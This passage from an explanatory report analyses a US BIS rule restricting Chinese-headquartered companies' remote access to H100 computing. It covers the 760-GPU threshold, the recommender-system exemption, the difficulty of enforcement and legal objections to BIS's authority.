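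Another difficulty arises when a customer rents 400 H100s from each of two competing providers and joins them with its own software. Neither provider exceeds the threshold alone, and neither can see what the other is supplying. BIS would have to decide whether the sites count as linked when only the customer links them, and what the providers should have known.

### What the rule asks of exporters and data centres

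A data centre operator has to count its covered customers' chips and find out who owns those customers. The exporter has to ask the operator for the results and keep records of them. According to National Law Review, if the operator can't or won't answer, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that when no licence is needed, the supplier must still tell the recipient that one will be needed if the use changes. It adds that the rule also applies when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for covered companies, so the exporter may have to ask about its customer's customers too.

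If a data centre starts serving covered customers above the threshold after the chips are sold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that the whole rule takes effect after 90 days, but the grace period applies only to those existing services.

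The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. A video platform that ranked clips on rented chips and also used them to train a chatbot would not qualify.

Inspectors have little physical evidence to examine. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 760 of the GPUs use roughly one megawatt and could fit in a corner of a large data centre. The evidence is in contracts, billing records and job-scheduling software, and most of it belongs to foreign companies. BIS can get some help from other governments. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The rule also threatens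 countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

Earlier that month, Nvidia had told data centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware reports. Under that condition, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, giving them more than six times the computing that BIS allows without a licence.

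### Objections to the November rule

The most serious objection is that BIS may lack the legal power to regulate remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power, which suggests that it did not already have it. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law.

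BIS answers that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", which already require a licence to send these chips to Chinese companies abroad. Formally, the rule controls the chips rather than the service. When a data centre switches them to a prohibited use, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, which the law lets it regulate. This argument is plausible for new exports, which involve shipping a controlled product and which BIS has long restricted by end use. It is less convincing for chips that stay in the same rack under the same owner. A court may not settle the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency.

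BIS also maintains that some of these rentals were illegal before November. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. WilmerHale report that BIS now applies this to data centres where a covered company buys the chips or uses more than half of the computing, and invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the 2023 text never expressly mentioned rented computing, and that companies were openly building a business on it. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) repeated that the licence requirement for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies was still in force, but also told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. The guidance supports BIS's claim that the requirement existed, but its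 passage on the requirement doesn't mention rented computing either.

Critics also call the threshold too low. WilmerHale compare it with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let companies ship more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence. BIS says it chose a level of computing that can train or run advanced models, and DeepSeek's experience gives this some support. Training V3 on 759 H800s, just within the limit, would have taken about five months instead of under two, if the chips had run as efficiently. A buyer can still train a strong model without exceeding the threshold, so it doesn't look too low, at least for training. It is harder on cloud companies, which can pass 760 H100s by serving a few ordinary business customers with Chinese parents.

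In its press release, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule, an unusual statement from the agency that issued it. WilmerHale take this as a sign that officials were divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.
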